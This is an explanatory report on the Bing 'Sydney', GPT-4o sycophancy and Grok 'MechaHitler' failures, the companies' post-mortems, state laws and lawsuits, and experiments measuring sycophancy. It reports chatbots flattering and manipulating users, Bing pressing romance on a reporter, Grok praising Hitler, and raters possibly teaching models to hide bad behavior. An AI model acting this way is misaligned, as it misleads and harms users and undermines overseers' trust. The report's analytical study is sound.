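# Public failures of deployed chatbots and where the policy response went

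## Background to the failures and the question

Between 2023 and 2026, several widely used chatbots failed in public. These chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. *Bing Unbound* recounts how Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that an update to its GPT-4o model had led ChatGPT to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive acts. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. After teenagers died by suicide, families sued the makers of ChatGPT and of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters.

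Researchers had described some of these faults in advance. In March 2021, almost two years before the Bing chatbot appeared, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) listed ways a language system might manipulate a person, including praise, guilt-tripping and threats to break off contact. The paper attributed such behavior to designers mistakenly rewarding something other than what they wanted. Six months later, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra called models that pursue only human approval "Sycophants", though she was writing about far more powerful systems. Sycophancy now means a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

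By October 2026, the word "sycophancy" had appeared in a statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits companies from giving users under 18 a chatbot whose replies engage in "flattery or sycophancy". The state attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation. Adults who pass an age check may still use chatbots that flatter them, and the act provides no money for research into why models flatter users or how to prevent it.

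Other laws and lawsuits of the period also dealt with children's accounts, warnings and marketing claims. Alignment research, the field that had described the faults, did receive large sums in 2026. It is much less clear what prompted this funding and whether the chatbot failures contributed to it.

### Timeline

- February 7, 2023: Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot, as TechFinitive reported in *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*.
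- February 17, 2023: Microsoft announces a cap on the length of chats, ten days after the launch by the count in Tech Wire Asia's *ChatGPT*.
- October 2024: A Florida mother sues Character.AI over the death of her teenage son.
- April 24–25, 2025: OpenAI rolls out the flattering GPT-4o update, which it starts to withdraw on April 28.
- July 2025: Grok posts antisemitic messages on the social network X.
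- August 2025: The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his death.
- September 2025: The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opens an inquiry into chatbots that children use as companions.
- October 13, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs California's first companion-chatbot law, as the Associated Press reported in *California governor signs law to protect kids from risks of AI chatbots* (2025).
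- November 2025: New York's first companion-chatbot law takes effect, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.
- December 2025: Forty-two attorneys general write to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, a letter that ConsumerAffairs described in *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.
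- January 2026: Character.AI and Google settle several suits over minors' use of chatbots, according to AlgeriaTech.
- June 2026: Florida's attorney general sues OpenAI, as Geo News noted in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).
- September 10, 2026: Newsom signs "Adam's Law", which National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* summarizes.
- October 14, 2026: Eight attorneys general sue OpenAI, each in a court of their own state, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) recount in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.
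- October 28, 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's ban on flattery toward minors, with effect from January 1, 2027, as the Associated Press reported in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

### How a chatbot gets its behavior

Most developers train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a network to predict the next word in a text by adjusting its internal connections. Training on much of the public web produces a base model that can continue almost any text but also reproduces the web's biases and errors. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on examples of good answers written by people or other models.

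The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules of behavior, and liked by users. When the score comes from people's ratings of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

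Two other influences, the system prompt and memory, change the text the model processes but not the trained network. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's first message. Late on a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce its flattery, then began the slower work of restoring the old model. With memory, the product stores facts about a user or pieces of old conversations and inserts them into new ones. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen ChatGPT's sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

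An invented example shows how a reward for approval can favor a pleasing answer over a true one. A user plans to put her savings into a café and asks a chatbot to look over her budget, which leaves out the rent. The candid answer points to the missing rent. The pleasing answer praises her courage and her eye for detail. Suppose the developer scores answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for user approval, and computes

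reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval,

where w is the weight on approval. The candid answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, the pleasing one 0.3 and 0.9. At w = 0.3 candor wins, 0.75 to 0.48. At w = 0.6 flattery wins, 0.66 to 0.60. The ranking flips at a weight of about 0.55, and training then pushes the model toward flattery across all the conversations that resemble this one, although nobody at the company asked for flattery.

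OpenAI said that its GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Researchers disagree about how much rewards contribute to sycophancy in general. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that human ratings in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic favor answers that match the user's beliefs, other things being equal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in that dataset and two others, often strongest where agreement was warranted. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models already showed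 at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, and the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These models were small, so the finding does not refute OpenAI's account of one update to a much larger model. It does suggest that a developer could remove every reward for approval and still release a sycophantic model, because models also learn sycophancy from the example answers used in training. Yang and colleagues point out that sycophancy is usually blamed on users' tastes, although developers choose the example answers.

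### Alignment research and alignment funding

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Kenton and colleagues described the basic problem as how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". They then asked what should count as what a human wants, which might be the person's instructions, revealed preferences or well-being. The café owner's click revealed a preference for praise, although it was in her interest to hear about the rent.

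Much of the field focuses on systems that do not exist yet. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concentrates on problems likely to get harder as AI approaches or passes human ability, though it also counts nearer-term technical problems as alignment research. It warns that RLHF may reinforce behavior that exploits the blind spots of human raters. Cotra added that when raters notice bad behavior and mark it down, the model may learn either to behave well or to hide the behavior better, and the two can look alike from outside.

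Cotra described a disagreement that bears on whether a flattering chatbot gives anyone a reason to fund alignment work. Optimists expect today's failures to offer practice on smaller versions of the hard problems, with solutions that scale up. Pessimists expect few chances to practice on the hardest parts, such as deliberate deception. For an optimist, the GPT-4o episode is an easy and useful test case. A pessimist could think that fixing it leaves the main danger untouched, so even people who want far more money for alignment may not think the chatbot failures justify it.

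Alignment funding here means money or computing time given specifically for alignment research. It comes from foundations, government grants and the companies' own budgets, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). This definition excludes much of what headlines call AI safety money. Britain announced about £600 million against AI threats in October 2026, but the largest share goes to biosecurity, and the £120 million for the country's AI Security Institute covers its work in general, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include "technical solutions to AI resilience", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of that may pay for alignment research, but the whole pledge can't be counted as alignment funding. A small grant can be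 easier to classify. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits and listed alignment failures among the topics it wanted studied. Credits for a project on that topic count as alignment funding.

### Who can order what

A public failure can lead to a product fix, liability for harm, a rule on conduct, or research funding. In the United States, different institutions control these responses and move at very different speeds.

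A company can fix its product by itself, often within days. On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited Bing to five turns per chat and 50 per day because, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, very long chats "can confuse the underlying chat model". That morning, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) had still reported the limit as a possibility. Such a fix can remove the symptom while leaving the cause unexplained. The company can also reverse it just as quickly, and Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns per chat.

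Liability claims go through the courts. Someone who says they were injured, or a state acting for its residents, must sue, and a judge or jury can then award damages or order changes. Many cases settle before a judgment.

Legislatures write rules on conduct, and in most states the attorney general enforces them. Attorneys general can also act without a new statute, since existing consumer-protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The eight suits of October 2026 rest on such laws. The plaintiffs seek penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Geo News also reported a proposed restriction on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, a demand that goes well beyond consumer protection. Such an order would give the company a strong motive to spend on alignment research, but it would not itself fund any.

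Foundations can give money as their trustees see fit, and companies can pay for research from revenue, but only Congress or a state legislature can appropriate public money. An attorney general who reads an alarming chat transcript can therefore sue within months but cannot set up a research program. This may explain part of the pattern, but it cannot explain all of it, because the New York and California legislatures can both fund research and regulate, and they responded to the chatbots with regulation.

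### What the evidence can establish

Developers' accounts are indispensable but hard to test, because developers know things about how they trained their models that no outsider can check. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o update an "early assessment". Experiments can isolate a cause, but only in the models and conditions that researchers choose, and they cannot establish how a chatbot affected a particular person. Lawsuits can make private chat logs and company documents public, but a complaint gives only one side's allegations, which remain untested if the case settles.

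Statutes and enforcement letters show exactly what was demanded, but evidence of the motive and the effect on actual chatbots has to come from other sources. Grant records give the donor, sum and stated purpose, but they omit most of what companies spend internally, so a gap in them is weak evidence that no money moved. Surveys capture answers to one wording of a question. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months of 2025 lobbying against California's AI bills, according to an advocacy group's count cited by the Associated Press, but that figure does not show how legislators would have voted without the lobbying. Policy theory offers possible explanations, such as the focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, but that explanation fits nearly any law passed after a scandal.

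A law that follows an incident may have other causes, as New York's may. One of its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, named Adam Raine's death as a reason to act, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. But the other sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had developed the bill with the attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to a statement on the New York State Senate website, and its age checks draw on a state law about addictive social-media feeds. Governor Hochul signed it during a reelection campaign, while Congress was doing little about AI. Deaths such as Raine's may have caused the law, or they may have hastened one that lawmakers already working on children and social media would have passed anyway. They may also have made the issue urgent while the older law served as a model.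 Telling these possibilities apart would require early drafts, the sponsors' earlier bills and a comparison with states that had no such case. A research grant announced a month after a chatbot scandal needs the same scrutiny before anyone attributes it to the scandal.

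## What the developers' accounts show about Bing, GPT-4o and Grok

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each publicly explained their chatbot's failure within about a week. Microsoft gave its diagnosis in two short points in a blog post, OpenAI described most of its release process, and xAI published the three lines of instructions it identified as the cause. All three had products to defend, and one way to check their accounts is to ask whether the stated cause could have produced everything users saw.

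### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft (2023) opened the new Bing to a limited group on February 7, with a waitlist for everyone else, and planned to reach millions of people within weeks. It wanted outsiders to use the product early because it expected their feedback to improve the models.

Some of these users soon got into arguments with Bing. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* (2023) quotes a conversation in which Bing said that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* had not come out yet because the year was still 2022. When the user disagreed, Bing blamed the user's phone and then the user: "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." Prakash noted that after another user turned out to be a journalist, Bing replied that it felt "betrayed and angry".

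The columnist Kevin Roose talked with Bing for two hours, according to Fortune (2023). He published the whole transcript, and the conversation reached the front page of the New York Times. Bing gave its name as Sydney, the developers' code name for the project, and wrote that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation. It also told Roose that it loved him and kept arguing that he was unhappy in his marriage.

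In a blog post eight days after the launch, Microsoft traced such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. It wrote that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model also tended to answer in the tone of the question. This fits how language models work, because the model continues the whole conversation as a text, including its own earlier replies, so a quarrel that has started makes more quarreling likely. Microsoft added that such replies took a lot of prompting to produce and that most people would never see them. The company told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so about one in ten reached that length. The blog post also reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's AI-written answers were a thumbs-up.

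On February 17, Microsoft responded by making users start a new topic after five turns and clearing the old conversation from the model's input. To justify the limit, the company cited usage data in which the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing also stopped discussing itself. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists both restrictions and notes that short chats also make it harder to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards step by step. When its Twitter chatbot Tay began posting racist messages seven years earlier, Microsoft had gone much further and taken it offline in less than a day.

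Many testers disliked the cap, and Microsoft began to loosen it after five days, to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. The company was already planning a daily limit of 100. It said in its announcement, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, that it intended to bring back longer chats. It later let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers, and added a counter under each reply to show how many turns remained. Microsoft eventually raised the limit to 15 turns a session and 150 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. It had first located the trouble at 15 questions. The company said it was improving the model in the meantime, but without details an outsider could not tell whether the model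 had become steadier or Microsoft more tolerant of the risk.

The episode prompted some early calls for legislation. In a New York Times opinion piece, the AI ethics consultant Reid Blackman argued that companies would not make expensive sacrifices for safety unless the law forced them to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also hinted at a need for regulation, but with future systems in mind. He called current tools "somewhat broken" but not very scary, and warned that scary ones might not be far off.

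Microsoft's explanation leaves some questions open. Bing could get the year wrong without a long chat, and that mistake more likely came from training text that ended before 2023. Mirroring could explain why Bing was rude to a rude user, but it fits less well with Roose's chat. In the published lines, Bing pushes a romance on him and contradicts him about his own marriage.

Microsoft had also received a warning on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on a Microsoft support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot turned rude when she compared it to a robot named Sofia, and that when she threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen to her. Fortune could not verify the replies, though they closely resemble what users saw in February. *This AI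 chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison) quotes another of them, "I am perfect and superior." A second forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what product the complaint was about, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023).

Executives nonetheless presented the behavior as something only a public release could reveal. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios that a company has to get a product out and test it with people, a remark that NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes critically. They may have been right about laboratories, but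 Gupta's complaint came from a test with real users, the method they were recommending, and Microsoft overlooked it. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run for a year in several markets with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, Matsakis reported.

It is still unclear which model Gupta was talking to. In February 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests in India used an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said he had also heard that Microsoft ran them without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body meant to review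 models for major risks before release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker report that Microsoft gave users in India an early version of ChatGPT without a mandatory safety review. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The confirmation would reverse Shaw's denial, but a second-hand report in one regional outlet is weak evidence of it. Microsoft has written that the board's procedures date from 2021 and that GPT-4 went through them. Microsoft's account and the New Yorker's could both be true if an unreviewed test came before a reviewed launch.

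The likely explanation for the insults depends on which model the Indian test used. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had received a complaint about a model closely related to its new product eleven weeks before the launch. If it was an older model, then two different models under one name produced much the same insults, which would suggest a shared cause, perhaps their instructions or the examples that shaped the Sydney persona. Microsoft discussed neither in its posts about long chats.

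Bing's failures may also have come from an unfinished model, with long conversations mainly giving its faults more opportunities to show. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

By April 2025 about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice. The new version of GPT-4o flattered them, backed up their doubts and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI explained itself twice in the week after the rollout. In the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had meant to make the chatbot's default personality more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation relatively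 thin. On May 2 the company published a much fuller account, which is unusually frank about how a bad update came to be released.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, its staff typically developed and tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

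The café example from the previous section shows how that can happen, though its numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights. The candid answer scores higher as long as the weight on user approval stays below about 0.55. Suppose the weight starts at 0.3 and two changes would each add 0.15. Either change alone raises it to 0.45, and the candid answer still scores higher, 0.68 to 0.57. Both together raise it to 0.6, and the flattering answer then scores higher. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, so the changes also need to be tested together.

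OpenAI tested GPT-4o as a whole in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on what a malicious user might do with the model, and also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The company had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to stop a release. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

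Experienced staff then talked with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had added a reward based on the same clicks. A model trained on users' approval should do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

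OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable results from automated and A/B tests and the unease of a few testers. It went with the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison, commenting on OpenAI's post-mortem, thought this was the biggest mistake.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The switch took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

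OpenAI also promised to change how it releases models:

- It would treat problems of behavior, including personality, deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch, even on indirect or qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
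- It would improve its offline evaluations and its A/B tests.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules of behavior.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In the shorter account, OpenAI had instead promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery only if users eventually came to resent being flattered, and OpenAI offered no evidence that they do. A choice of personalities could even make the problem worse for someone who picks one that always agrees.

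In December 2025, more than seven months after the rollback, 42 attorneys general sent a letter complaining of "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. By then, families had sued OpenAI over deaths.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and more specific than Microsoft's, but the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, which would have been the most direct test of its theory. It also gave no figures from the A/B test and did not say how many testers had objected. OpenAI's first account presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, which is hard to reconcile with its second, where the April update introduced them as an additional reward signal. It may have used the clicks in some other way before. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using this data in this way for the first time after collecting it for years.

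OpenAI also did not publish a measure of how sycophantic the older model had been. It described that model's answers as "more balanced". Users got back a version that flattered them less than the April update, but outsiders could not tell whether it still flattered them a good deal.

### Grok, July 2025

Anyone on X can tag Grok in a thread and it replies publicly, so strangers' posts, including those of extremists, become part of the text the model responds to. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted that people with certain Jewish surnames kept turning up in left-wing activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025) collected the posts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some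 of the Nazi references were unprompted.

The explanations changed over the following days. That evening Grok posted that the messages were an error "from an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot generates accounts of its own workings the same way it generates any other text. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which is close to describing sycophancy but does not explain the posts that nobody had prompted. Late on Friday, xAI apologized and gave a technical explanation.

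According to that account, the company changed some of the code behind Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's staff ran ablations, removing one element at a time to see which mattered, and identified three instructions as the cause. The first was to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's view, these instructions had made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and follow the lead of hateful posts already in a thread.

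The faulty code ran for 16 hours, so it would have stopped at about 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. in New York) on July 8. This is consistent with Czopek, who dates Grok's post about an error to around that hour. xAI had switched off Grok's replies while it looked for the fault. It then removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new system prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model.

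Reporters had several reasons to doubt that this explanation was complete. A few days before the outburst, over the July 4 weekend, xAI had revised Grok's published instructions so that it would assume media viewpoints were biased and not shy away from politically incorrect claims. The lines that xAI said it had added by accident were therefore similar in spirit to lines it had just added on purpose. The Decoder pointed out that the repaired prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that Grok could support them with empirical evidence.

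The other reason for doubt was Grok's training data. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. In June, Musk had asked X users for things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training, and users replied with claims that secondhand smoke is harmless and that Covid vaccines killed millions. Mahadevan also said that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, which gives xAI's account some support.

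Both views could be right. Ablations can show that the model stops praising Hitler when certain lines are removed, which would make those lines necessary but not necessarily sufficient, because a differently trained model given the same lines might have been no worse than blunt. xAI described only experiments to find which lines were responsible. Running the three lines on other companies' models would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

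The Decoder went further, calling the explanation "a flimsy excuse" and attributing the trouble to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. Its best evidence concerns Grok 4, the model xAI released on July 9, whose visible reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts before it answered questions on immigration, abortion and the Middle East. xAI said it would correct this behavior in the model itself, so the company accepted that a new prompt would not fix every political fault. But consulting Musk's posts is very different from praising Hitler, and the evidence about Musk's aims does not establish what in the training made the posts praising Hitler possible.

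xAI had also blamed altered instructions twice before in 2025. In February users found that Grok was under orders to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer attributed the order to an employee who had earlier worked at OpenAI, and the company withdrew it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

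Less than two months later, a change in the code restored instructions that xAI said it had not meant to use. A review of edits to the prompt might well miss such a change, and publishing the prompt would not necessarily expose it if the old lines entered by another route, as xAI's description suggests. In July, xAI again promised to clean up the code and publish the prompt. Outsiders would still know little about Grok's training data or how xAI tries to align the model.

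### What the repairs changed

| Repair | Timing | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bing: five turns per session | 10 days after launch | Length of use |
| Bing: no discussion of itself | The same day | Permitted topics |
| GPT-4o: new system prompt | 3 days after the rollout began | Instructions |
| GPT-4o: return to the previous model | Started the next day, took about 24 hours | The trained model |
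| Grok: replies switched off | 16 hours after the faulty update | Availability |
| Grok: old instructions removed | Within four days | Instructions and the code around them |

Only OpenAI replaced a trained model to repair the fault, going back to an earlier one. xAI moved from Grok 3 to Grok 4 on July 9, but it had planned that update before the outburst, according to Czopek. None of the three companies announced that it had retrained its chatbot to remove the fault before returning it to ordinary use. OpenAI said it was refining its training techniques, and Microsoft said it was improving its model, but those were plans for later versions.

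OpenAI and xAI both changed their models' instructions, but only xAI considered that a sufficient fix. OpenAI used a new system prompt to limit the damage for a day or so, then withdrew the model because it believed the fault came from training. xAI believed the fault came from the instructions. If xAI was wrong and training was at fault, the same model could produce similar posts when another prompt or a determined user pushed it in that direction.

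Microsoft's five-turn cap on conversations made the model's tendencies less likely to appear but did not change them. That was a sensible emergency measure for a search engine, whose users mostly want a quick answer. It would be much harder to apply to a companion chatbot, because people use those for long, intimate conversations.

All of these repairs took less time and money than research, and once the faulty version was gone there was less public pressure to find the cause. OpenAI's promised tests for sycophancy are a partial exception, since someone has to define and measure the fault before a company can block a launch over it. The explanations from Microsoft and xAI included no comparable test.

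## What experiments show about flattery and emotional reliance

Researchers published a way to measure sycophancy in October 2023, 18 months before OpenAI released its flattering update. Their results and later ones bear on whether funding research would have been a sensible response to the chatbot failures. The case for funding is stronger if flattery follows from training models on human approval, because it may then come back in forms that tests miss. If flattery is an ordinary product defect, a company can find it with tests and remove it at its own expense.

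### How much approval rewards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* provides much of the evidence that human ratings teach chatbots to flatter. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants tended to praise a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly conceded a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

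To find out why, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, in which a person had marked the better answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

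Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability, where a sum of zero gives 50%. A weight of 0.24 would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which is about the largest effect any single feature had. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful answers were also more likely to win.

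A small bias in people's ratings can matter more once developers automate it, usually by training a second model, called a preference model, to predict the ratings and using its scores as the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually favored a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the flattering answer higher in 45% of cases. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 flattering answers and the workers could not look anything up.

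Some but not all kinds of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, and the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found a weaker result in the same data and two other datasets, also checked whether the user was right. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the preferred answer and the other answer were equally agreeable.

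| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

A large difference between datasets, not visible in the averages, appeared when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong. The gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers in open-ended chats. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points. How far approval rewards flattery therefore seems to depend on whom a company asks and about what. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to OpenAI's thumbs-up data, which came from users rating replies to their own messages, so its results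 make OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update more believable.

Many developers now use a model to grade responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with a model trained on criteria that played those values down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

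### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Across all the study's material, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

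The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise mend the relationship. Two experiments with written scenarios and another 1,605 people produced larger effects. In letters to the other person, half of those who had been flattered apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives slightly different totals because it does not include one of the scenario experiments.

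People rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more inclined to come back. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor the belief that a person had written the advice made a detectable difference to how far it swayed them. Making a chatbot sound less warm would therefore probably not fix the problem on its own.

The main weakness is that the study compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so the gap may owe as much to criticism as to flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain this choice by saying that readers tended to take "neutral" answers as approval. They also measured what people said they would do and did not check whether anyone later apologized.

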